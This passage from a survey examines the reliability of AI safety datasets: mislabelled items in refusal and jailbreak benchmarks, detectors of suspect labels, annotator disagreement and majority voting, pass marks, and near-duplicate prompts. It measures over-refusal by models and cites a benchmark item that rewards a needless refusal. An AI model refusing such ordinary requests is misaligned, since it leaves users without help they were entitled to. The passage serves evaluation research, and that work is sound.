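If a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two filters is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 6% wrong labels, a two-point lead therefore looks like 1.76 points. The better filter still comes out ahead on average, but the test needs about 29% more items (1/0.88²) to show the lead as clearly. With 20% wrong labels, it needs nearly three times as many. At 50%, the labels are random and the measured gap disappears.

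### Errors that all go one way

That arithmetic is fairly reassuring, but it holds only if the errors are random. Many safety datasets give every item the same label, so their errors can only go one way. OR-Bench-Hard-1K, for example, tests for false refusals, so all its prompts are supposed to be safe. According to *DDOR* (2026), it includes a question about how to disguise illicit funds in financial records. Several models voted on OR-Bench's candidate prompts, but the final decision relied on the outputs of one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A model like that may answer a harmful request because its safety training is weak.

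A hypothetical test of this kind has 1,000 prompts, 60 of which are really harmful. A model that answers the 940 safe prompts and refuses the 60 harmful ones makes no mistakes, but its reported false refusal rate is 6%. A second model refuses 19 of the safe prompts and helps with all the harmful ones. It is worse in both respects, yet its reported rate is 1.9%. These labelling errors reverse the order of the two models, whereas random errors would have shrunk the gap between them.

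Of the 315 prompts included as attacks in MultiJail, the multilingual jailbreak set, 45 appear to be benign. Under a scoring rule that treats every answer as a failure, a model that rightly answered only those 45 would be rated 14% unsafe.

*ORFuzz* (2025) reports that false refusal datasets are significantly misaligned with human evaluators, but some of its evidence concerns items that are too easy rather than mislabeled. For example, XSTest's question about how to kill a Python process is correctly labeled, but none of the five models tested refused it.

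### Bias benchmarks read by hand

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) looked for faulty items in four bias benchmarks made of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Four of the researchers read items from all the datasets and drew up a list of faults, from typos to pairs that don't express a stereotype. They then checked random samples of 100 items against the list.

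| Dataset | Pairs in dataset | No fault found | No fault beyond basic wording and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, choice of word within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |

Crowdworkers wrote the material in both datasets. The other two benchmarks, written by researchers, had a larger share of faultless items, with 58% in Winogender and 38% and 22% in the two halves of WinoBias.

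One StereoSet item filed under race opens with a person who likes Norwegian salmon (misspelled), then compares two sentences about an exchange student, one saying the student is good at art and drama and the other at football. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one. In another, Vince has very little money because he is either "poor" or "rich". If a model gives the "poor" version a higher probability, that reflects the meaning of the word and is little evidence of prejudice.

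The 97% failure rate for CrowS-Pairs reflects a strict standard, under which inconsistent punctuation was enough to fail an item. The last column is fairer, and it still shows a more serious fault in 93% of the sampled pairs. These figures are rough, since a result of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 8%. Few of the faults are label errors in the narrow sense. The salmon item, for example, has no correct label because nobody can say which answer would reveal a racial stereotype.

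### How software finds suspicious labels

Checking labels by hand is expensive for large datasets. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate that collecting ten human judgements per label for about two million comments would cost roughly two million dollars. They developed a cheaper method that checks a dataset's existing labels against one another.

The method first turns each text into an embedding and finds its nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar meanings. It assumes that near neighbours share the same true label. For example, a comment labelled "non-toxic" might have ten nearest neighbours, eight of them labelled "toxic". Its score is the cosine similarity between its neighbours' split, (0.2, 0.8), and its own label, (1, 0), which is 0.24. If nine of the ten were labelled "non-toxic", the score would be 0.99. The software ranks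 comments with the same label by this score, and those with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The method decides how many labels to flag by estimating how often they are wrong. If three similar comments share a true label, the frequency of a pattern of given labels, such as toxic, toxic, non-toxic, depends only on the error rates and on how common each class is. Zhu and colleagues count these patterns and solve for the error rates and class frequencies. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the expected share of errors among, for example, the "non-toxic" labels, and flag that share of the list, starting with the lowest scores.

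Other detectors use a classifier instead of neighbours. Researchers split the data into, say, five parts, train the classifier on four and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. They repeat this with a newly trained classifier for each of the other parts. In this procedure, called cross-validation, each prediction comes from a classifier that was not trained on the item in question. An item is suspicious if the classifier confidently predicts a label different from the one in the dataset.

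Either way, the output is a list of items for people to check.

### Error rates in training data for harmless models

Zhu and colleagues applied the neighbour method to five collections used to train harmless language models. One of them, Civil Comments, has seven kinds of label, each counted as a separate dataset, which makes 11 datasets in total.

| Collection | Contents | Labels flagged as wrong |
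|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | About 2 million online comments | Toxicity 4.82%, severe toxicity 5.40%, obscenity 2.22%, sexually explicit 2.35%, identity attack 5.74%, insult 4.39%, threat 3.95% |
| BeaverTails | Over 300,000 prompts with responses | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | Over 300,000 prompts with two responses each | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | About 40,000 conversations | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Over 42,000 pairs of conversations | 15.11% |

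The average rate of suspected label errors across the 11 datasets is 6.16%. These errors include both harmless text labeled as harmful and harmful text labeled as harmless. A comment that called an analogy "silly and flawed" was labeled "toxic", while one that accused a professor and his comrades of having blood on their hands was labeled "non-toxic". BeaverTails labels as "unsafe" an exchange in which an assistant told a user that there was no legal way to hack Amazon for free books.

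The percentages in the table are the shares of labels that were flagged, and nobody checked most of those flags. For toxicity, Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators reread 2,000 comments, 1,000 flagged and 1,000 not. The annotators disagreed with the original label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. Flagging helps, since it more than doubles the chance of finding an error. But more than half of the flags were false alarms, so automatically changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and made 585 correct ones wrong.

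The 189 errors among unflagged comments matter even more, because only 4.82% of all comments have a flag and the unflagged sample represents the rest. When each sample is weighted by its share of the dataset, the annotators' answers imply that about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong (0.048 × 0.415 + 0.952 × 0.189) and that the method finds only about a tenth of the errors. The 69% hit rate that Zhu and colleagues report (415 out of 604) applies only to a sample in which half the comments have flags. They also estimate from pattern counts that 30% of harmless comments have a toxic label and 23% of toxic comments have a harmless one, which again points to an error rate much higher than 4.82%.

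Different standards probably account for some of that 20%. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold for a toxic label at 0.3, so about three toxic votes from ten raters were enough. An annotator who goes by their own opinion will often disagree with the label on a comment near that threshold, which may be a difference of opinion rather than a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the method cuts the human work of finding toxic comments mislabelled as non-toxic by about 90%, assuming that such comments make up 3% of all comments. If they are more common, people reading at random would find them faster and the method would save less work.

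### Preferences mistaken for verdicts

The two highest rates in the table largely result from how Zhu and colleagues converted the data. Anthropic Harmless records which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", so a pair of equally harmful conversations always produces a wrong label. They acknowledge that this caused most of the noise. The estimated error rates for the converted data were about 50% in both directions, which is what random labels would give.

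They also split the Red-Team conversations into single exchanges, and each exchange kept the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labeled "harmful", a user asks for help coming up with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The label presumably reflects something later in the conversation.

The original labels may be correct by their own definitions, but people may read "less harmful" as "harmless". To measure the difference, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the preferred conversations, about 4,200. In 43.7% of them, the assistant had said something harmful, and annotators had preferred it only because the alternative was worse. In another 44.5%, the assistant had avoided harm by failing, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. Only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or an explanation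 of why the request was harmful.

The preferred conversations make up about half of the converted dataset. If 43.7% of their "harmless" labels are wrong, then about 22% of all the labels are wrong, even before counting mistakes in the other half. The neighbour method flagged only 15%. Developers have trained more than 200 models on the larger Anthropic collection that contains these pairs. A model trained on these preferences could learn that gibberish is a good response to a dangerous question.

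### Relabelling studies from 2026

More recent projects have relabelled data for content filters, usually to build a better training set. They provide useful evidence about labelling errors, but their headline percentages are easy to misread.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled part of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with harm labels. They trained a group of classifiers on one part of the data and used them to predict the probability that each remaining prompt was harmful. They sent the prompts with the least certain predictions, those between 0.35 and 0.65, to human annotators, who described what the user was trying to achieve and then gave a harm label. The annotators' labels matched the original ones for 72% of the 1,275 prompts.

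The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the 28% figure can't be applied to WildGuardMix as a whole. About 70% of the prompts they chose were adversarial, and the disagreements were concentrated among those. The annotators also disagreed with one another: on the 225 prompts labelled by more than one annotator, agreement on the two-way label was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance. If safe and harmful prompts were about equally common, that corresponds to matching labels about 78% of the time. The new labels therefore agreed with the old ones almost as often as with each other, and many of the 28% may be judgement calls.

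Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled a larger set of 32,460 items from nine datasets, including WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. They replaced the old labels with a single scheme of 15 harm categories. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled every item. All three agreed on 20,133 items, and the researchers accepted those labels. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

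The 38% that went to people isn't an error rate either, since the models had to agree on the categories of harm as well as on whether the item was safe. Relying on agreement between models saves a lot of work, but it can hide shared mistakes. If all three models misread slang in the same way, the wrong label goes into the dataset without a human seeing it.

Some datasets label a tested model's responses, and a faulty scoring rule can make those labels wrong. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe finding such faults while evaluating Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They tested it on 44 benchmarks for problems such as flattery, deception and prompt injection, and investigated cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label. This changed their view of the labels in eight benchmarks.

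Only four of the eight benchmarks had a defect in the scoring rule or the judge. Two of these test for flattery, one for prompt injection, and one for whether a model declines to answer when it should. In the other four, all from a set of text adventure games called MACHIAVELLI, the labels depended on information that Jev hadn't received. A confident disagreement can therefore mean that the checker is missing context. Guo and colleagues class the labels of another 25 of the 44 benchmarks as unvalidated, so the true number of defective benchmarks is probably higher than four.

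### Items that stronger models get "wrong"

A different clue comes from test results. On most items, stronger models choose the recorded answer more often than weaker ones do. If the recorded answer is wrong, the pattern tends to reverse. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to look for errors in seven benchmarks, with results from 114 models. Their version of item response theory gives the probability that a model matches the recorded answer as

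c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, and the item's difficulty b and sharpness a mean the same as in the MultiJail analysis. The lower limit c allows for lucky guesses. The upper limit d is the chance that an extremely strong model would match the recorded answer. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the curve with d = 0 fits better.

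Three of the seven benchmarks have safety sections: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They test whether a judge or reward model can pick the best of several responses. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones.

| Safety section | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 398 | 15 (4%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 328 | 24 (7%) |
| RM-Bench, easy | 691 | 41 (6%) |
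| RM-Bench, normal | 786 | 38 (5%) |
| RM-Bench, hard | 955 | 46 (5%) |

The RM-Bench rows overlap because the benchmark presents each pair of responses in several styles, and a wrong label carries over to all of them. The analysis also left out items on which all the models agreed, and these were common in the safety sections.

One RM-Bench prompt is "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The response labelled better declines to help and lectures the user on sportsmanship. The response labelled worse mistakes the question for one about domestic violence, but does suggest learning the game. For another prompt, the response labelled better invents a slang meaning to explain why brown rice can't speak correct English, while the one labelled worse points out that the question makes no sense. RM-Bench's makers had GPT-4o write a helpful response to each harmless prompt and had an over-cautious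 version of it write a refusal. They labelled the responses according to these instructions, so the label no longer fits when the "helpful" version refuses anyway. Human checks evidently missed some of these cases.

To estimate how often the flags were right, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh arguments from models on both sides. Across all seven benchmarks, it rated 81% of the flagged items wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. The researchers read every item with a strong signal, apart from those in a graduate-level science test, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label they considered debatable. They describe the output as a queue for review, and some flags do seem to be mistaken. The method flagged six items in the science test, whose answers the researchers treat as correct because experts had checked them. On those six, the stronger models had apparently chosen the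 same plausible wrong answer.

The flagged items can also help identify models that may have seen the wrong labels in training, or that their developers may have tuned too closely to a benchmark. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect labels in the preference benchmarks 78% of the time, while its peers did so 38% of the time. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which explanation applied, because the training data isn't public.

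### Errors too common to stand out

All of these automatic methods look for labels that break a pattern, so they can miss mistakes that annotators make consistently. If annotators mark every comment containing the word "kill" as toxic, a comment about killing the lights has neighbours with the same wrong label, and a classifier trained on the data learns to predict "toxic" for it. Neither method flags the comment. If a few annotators had correctly marked such comments as harmless, the software would flag those labels instead.

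In an extreme case from outside safety research, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If the test portion has the same overall error rate, a perfect classifier would score about 89.5% on it. At that rate, a model could reach the best reported score, 98.8%, only by reproducing nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training data, which helps models reproduce these errors. A label-error detector built on such a model would miss most of them.

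Larson and Leach found the errors by checking the whole collection against written definitions of the categories, which the original release lacked. For a safety dataset of ordinary size, a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If people check 400 items and find 24 wrong labels, the estimate is 6%, plus or minus a little over two percentage points.

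## When annotators disagree about what is harmful

A checker can call a label wrong only if the dataset's definition of harm determines the correct label. Often it doesn't, so the recorded label can depend on which annotators the dataset's makers asked and how they combined the answers.

### Three causes of disagreement

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. Some annotators are careless or misunderstand the task. Some instructions are ambiguous; for example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. And some annotators understand the task but see harm differently because of their values or experience. The remedies are, respectively, better quality control, clearer instructions, and a decision about whose view should count.

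Careless annotators can be identified by signs that have little to do with the content they rate. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of 123 annotators for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In a companion analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) also looked for people who disagreed with everyone else unusually often. This sign is riskier to rely on because honest people with minority views also disagree often, so the researchers inspected each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone. Showing people the same item twice would be a clearer test, because careless annotators tend to contradict themselves, while people with unusual values mostly don't.

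Researchers can rewrite instructions to find out whether they are unclear. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed 74% of the time. The second group was given a short definition of hate speech and agreed 73% of the time, while the third was given detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. People following detailed guidelines have to set their own views aside, which suppresses differences in values as well as misunderstandings, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the first two groups were confused.

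Disagreements that come from differences in values tend to follow a pattern that the annotators can explain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of joint training and had them rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the AI's limits, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

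Jafari and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about values. It also looks like a gap in the rubric. One more sentence might have closed that gap, but writing it would have meant siding with one of the psychiatrists. Oesterling and colleagues likewise acknowledge that unclear instructions and different values are hard to separate.

Their own method infers each annotator's private rules from the labels. They tagged the DICES conversations with concepts such as "the model changes the subject", fitted a few if-then rules to each person's labels, and compared these with rules fitted to expert labels. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions left open. In tests with language models as annotators,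 such rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. The rules show which features accompany an "unsafe" label, but not why a person objects to those features.

### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but people who assign labels at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90% of items safe and agree on 90% of items. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, both would have said "safe" on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. Out of 100 items, they both call 85 safe and 5 unsafe, and they disagree on 10. They therefore agree on only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them calls unsafe.

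If each had called half the items safe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the people. (The Brennan–Prediger version, which assumes that every option is equally likely, gives 0.80 in both cases.)

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for graded scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a similar measure for numerical scores. For all of them, 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means almost none beyond chance. In the Twitter experiment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines.

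### The DICES dataset

Most annotation projects use three to five people per conversation, which is too few to show how opinion divides. DICES, a set of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, uses far more. For 990 of the conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 173 annotators in India and the United States and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For the other 350, they used 123 annotators, all living in the United States, who each rated every conversation. They planned to have equal numbers in 12 groups, made by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups, but the final pool of 104 was less balanced, with 49 members of Generation Z and 27 people from Generation X or older.

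Annotators of the smaller part answered 16 safety questions about each conversation. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe", even if the annotator's only complaint was that the chatbot had promoted a brand. About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Homan and colleagues give an example in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators.

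Gaps this wide were not typical. Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were about half those for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call one unsafe. The results for age are unusable as published because they contradict each other. Older people gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a chart caption. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, but these can't all be due to the annotators, because the last phase used new conversations as well as new people.

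### Newer datasets with many annotators

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied a similar design to AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. Each image has 20 to 30 or more ratings, drawn from 637 annotators in 30 demographic groups. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, Black annotators gave a higher score than White annotators with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability that women gave a higher score than men was 0.55. Both gaps shrank when people estimated how harmful others would find the image.

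Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in scores. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. Yet individuals had stable standards, which demographic groups captured poorly. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when given examples of that person's other ratings, compared with 25 when given group averages.

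Both datasets deliberately favour contested items, so they don't show how common disagreement is in ordinary safety data.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) re-analysed eight datasets, including DICES and DIVE. On average, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the variation between annotators, and so did cultural region. Region still helped to predict ratings in six of the eight datasets after the researchers controlled for demographics.

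They also divided countries into four groups by their answers to the World Values Survey, and estimated that about 10% of items were unsafe according to exactly one group. That figure is fragile because their method accepts groups of only three people, so two "unsafe" votes can be enough to flag an item if the other groups clearly consider it safe. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

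Reliable comparisons may need even larger pools of annotators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number of annotators per DICES item at 40 if the analysis treats each annotator's ratings as independent of one another, and at 100 if it accounts for each annotator's rating habits across items.

### Published agreement figures

Agreement varies widely, even when the same annotators rate different material. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, annotators agreed fairly well on whether prompts were harmful but much less on models' responses. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated each response from four models, and they agreed least about Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses and most about GPT-4o's.

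| Material | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts, personal views | 20 | Fleiss' kappa 0.20 |
| Twitter posts, detailed guidelines | 20 | Fleiss' kappa 0.78 |
| WildGuardMix, difficult prompts relabelled by Ferrao and colleagues | 2 or more | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| DIVE images | 20 or more | Inter-rater reliability 0.24 |
| DisaBench prompts | 4 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.63 |
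| DisaBench responses | 2 or more | Cohen's kappa 0.31 on average |
| Four models' responses to attacks | 17 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the model |
| Mental health responses | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the question |

These numbers can't be used to rank the datasets, because the statistics, scales and items differ. A low value can also mean that nearly all the responses were alike. If one model almost always refuses, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower alpha, as in the kappa example. A psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 has a similar effect on the ICC.

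Another reason for caution is that annotators can largely agree on which harms are worse but disagree about how severe they are. In DisaBench, one annotator's median harm score was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order.

### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets reduce the ratings to one label by majority vote. The lynching conversation becomes "unsafe", just as it would if all 104 people had objected. With a typical panel, even that label depends on who is chosen. If 61 in 104 people would call an item unsafe, a random panel of three reaches a different verdict about 37% of the time, and a panel of five about 34%.

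Majority voting also discards objections that come mainly from one group. In one DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly before changing the subject. Oesterling and colleagues found that millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators tended to accept it. For most demographic groups, they found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

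Majority-vote labels don't show a model where annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that models trained on such labels make overconfident predictions on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive language. The evidence comes from one dataset, HateXplain, and one type of model. A two-to-one split may also mean only that one annotator misread the post.

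Some benchmark makers drop items when annotators disagree too much. This can remove the cases that matter most. For example, the psychiatrists' scores differed more on responses to suicidal users than on responses about ADHD.

### Noise or information

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether they want annotators to apply one standard or give their own opinions. Under the first approach, called prescriptive, dataset makers treat disagreement as a fault and try to fix it by training annotators or improving the guidelines. This approach suits a social media company that needs to apply its content policy consistently. The written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. However, annotators can all apply a bad rule consistently.

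Under the descriptive approach, the dataset keeps the full distribution of answers. This preserves minority views and separates clear cases from contested ones, but it also preserves mistakes, and representing a population may take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement in DICES from error and poor task design. The benchmark developers interviewed by Li and colleagues were divided in much the same way.

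### Choosing a single pass mark

Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot if no more than 5% of its responses to a fixed set of prompts are unsafe. Under the prescriptive approach, trained annotators apply a written policy, give each response one label and count the failures. Other trained annotators can repeat the test, and a developer whose chatbot fails can see which rules it broke.

The result still depends on who sets the standard. For the 350 DICES conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the panel's majority vote with labels from safety experts, the kind of people who write annotators' guidelines. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The unsafe rate for the same responses was therefore 26 percentage points higher under the experts' standard, so a 5% limit has no clear meaning until the regulator specifies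 whose labels count. The diverse panel was more lenient than the experts here, which shows that a more diverse panel will not necessarily be stricter.

Keeping the full distribution of annotators' judgments doesn't produce a pass mark either, because the regulator still needs a rule to turn that distribution into a number. Suppose two chatbots each give 200 responses. Everyone objects to 10 of chatbot A's responses, and nobody objects to the rest. One in five people, all from the same demographic group, object to 50 of chatbot B's responses.

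| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of "unsafe" ratings | 5% | 5% |
| Response is unsafe if most people object | 5% | 0% |
| Response is unsafe if most members of any group object | 5% | 25% |

Chatbot B passes under the first two rules and fails badly under the third. The regulator can see this choice between rules in the distribution but would not have seen it in a majority vote.

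The third rule protects minorities but needs many annotators from each group. Suppose one in five people in every group would object to a response, so no group has a majority against it. With three annotators from each of four groups, there is still about a 36% chance that most of the annotators from at least one group will object. With 25 annotators from each group, this would almost never happen.

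Setting separate standards for different countries can resolve part of the disagreement. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators judge whether a response encourages harm, illegal acts or danger in the legal and social context of a particular place, so a response can pass in one country and fail in another. People within a country still disagree, and the benchmark's four annotators for each of three Indian language groups are too few to measure that disagreement.

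A written policy is a better basis for a single pass mark than the distribution of annotators' ratings, because somebody has to choose the standard and defend it. The distribution can inform that policy and show how much the result depends on disputed responses. A tester could calculate the score twice, counting every disputed response as safe the first time and unsafe the second. If the chatbot passes both times, the regulator can approve it without settling the disputes.

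## Templated, synthetic and near-duplicate items

Applying a pass mark such as 5% means counting each item as separate evidence. This overstates how much evidence many safety datasets provide, because their makers produced the items from a few sentence patterns, had a language model write them, or copied them from older datasets.

### How dataset makers produce items

Röttger and colleagues recorded how the items in each of the 144 datasets they reviewed were created. Twenty-six datasets (18%) are templated, meaning that people wrote sentences with blanks and a program filled them in many combinations. Templates are most common in tests for bias, where 16 of the 33 datasets use them. Language models wrote all the items in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and the model was usually a version of GPT-3.5. Some datasets combine methods. For example, one team used a Llama model to expand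 a small set of expert-written requests for help with cyberattacks into 1,000 prompts.

The share of datasets that took items from older datasets rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% (34 of 59) in 2024, and ten of those 34 consisted entirely of such items. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the field is maturing. But a model that scores well on three datasets may have been tested on some of the same prompts each time.

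### Size without variety

Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022, *I'm sorry to hear that*) built HolisticBias, a dataset about people's identities, from 26 templates (such as "What do you think about [plural noun phrase]?"), 30 nouns (such as "grandmother") and 594 descriptors (such as "Catholic" or "Deaf"). These can be combined in 463,320 ways, and the dataset has 459,758 sentences, so it includes nearly every combination. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) later reported more than 472,000 sentences, still from 26 templates.

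All of these sentences are built from 650 short pieces of text. A 27th template would add nearly 18,000 sentences but only one new way of talking about somebody. The list of descriptors is varied, and more than two dozen people, many of them from the groups concerned, helped to write it. But a researcher studying how a model treats left-handed people gets about 770 sentences built on 26 templates, a much smaller test than the total number of sentences suggests.

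*SORRY-Bench* has 440 basic requests and another 8,800 variants, made by putting each request into 20 other forms, including slang, misspellings, Morse code and Tamil. The variants help test whether the way a request is written changes a model's behaviour, but they don't add any new harmful requests.

### How to measure near-duplicates

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

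similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Software compares all the pairs (19,900 in a dataset of 200 items) and groups the items whose similarity exceeds a set threshold.

At a similarity threshold of 0.7, a shared subject may be enough to link two prompts, while at 0.99 they have to be almost word for word the same. Researchers can therefore report results at several thresholds and run the same software on a reference set for comparison. The reference set should be the same size, because an item in a set of 5,000 has about ten times as many possible matches as an item in a set of 500. Ideally it should also be about as narrow in subject, since a specialised dataset will usually look repetitive beside a broad one. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent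 Laundering*, found considerably more duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench than in a reference set of school mathematics problems at most of the thresholds they tested.

A simpler method compares words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "How do I sneak a sandwich into a cinema?" and "How do I sneak a pizza into a cinema?" share seven of nine words, so their similarity is 0.78. A clean-up using the common threshold of 0.8 would keep both. "What's the best way to smuggle food past the ushers?" shares no words with either and scores 0, though it is a request for much the same help. Comparing embeddings would probably catch that match.

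### Duplicates in harmful-prompt datasets

In the best-known example, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) read the 520 prompts in AdvBench and counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*). A model's responses to those requests alone can change its unsafe rate on AdvBench by up to 4.6 percentage points.

Souly and colleagues say that prompts written by language models are generally prone to repetition and to questions that nobody could answer. One such prompt asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Handwritten datasets have similar problems. One includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model can't reveal unless it was in the training data.

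Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, checked their own dataset for near-duplicates in more detail than most dataset makers do. The dataset has 200 questions from four sources and tests how much models help with chemical and biological harm. They compared overlapping eight-character strings and counted two questions as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. All the near-duplicates were in one source, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, where 66 questions formed only 28 groups, the largest with 12 questions. A search for exact copies would have found none in the dataset.

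Counting each group once leaves 162 questions instead of 200. When Jin and colleagues recalculated their results that way, the order of the 12 models hardly changed (the correlation between old and new figures was 0.99), but some individual figures did. The share of questions on which Claude Opus 4.5 gave no harmful help rose from 23.0% (46 of 200) to 28.4% (46 of 162). Because the count stayed at 46, the model must have complied with every question that had a near-duplicate. The repeated protocol questions had made it look more willing to help than it was on the rest of the test.

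SORRY-Bench checked its 440 requests for overlap with more than 3,600 prompts from the older datasets it drew on. Only 26 were identical to an older prompt, but 75 (17%) had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with one.

Researchers who pool datasets can easily miss this kind of overlap. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and OR-Bench, then removed only 27 as duplicates, leaving 1,946. StrongREJECT alone took about a tenth of its 313 prompts from AdvBench, so the clean-up probably caught exact copies but missed reworded ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used a looser rule for its set of 200 prompts, keeping only the shorter of any two with a word overlap above 0.8. That rule would still keep similar prompts with less word overlap, such as the sandwich and pizza prompts.

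### How many independent items a dataset is worth

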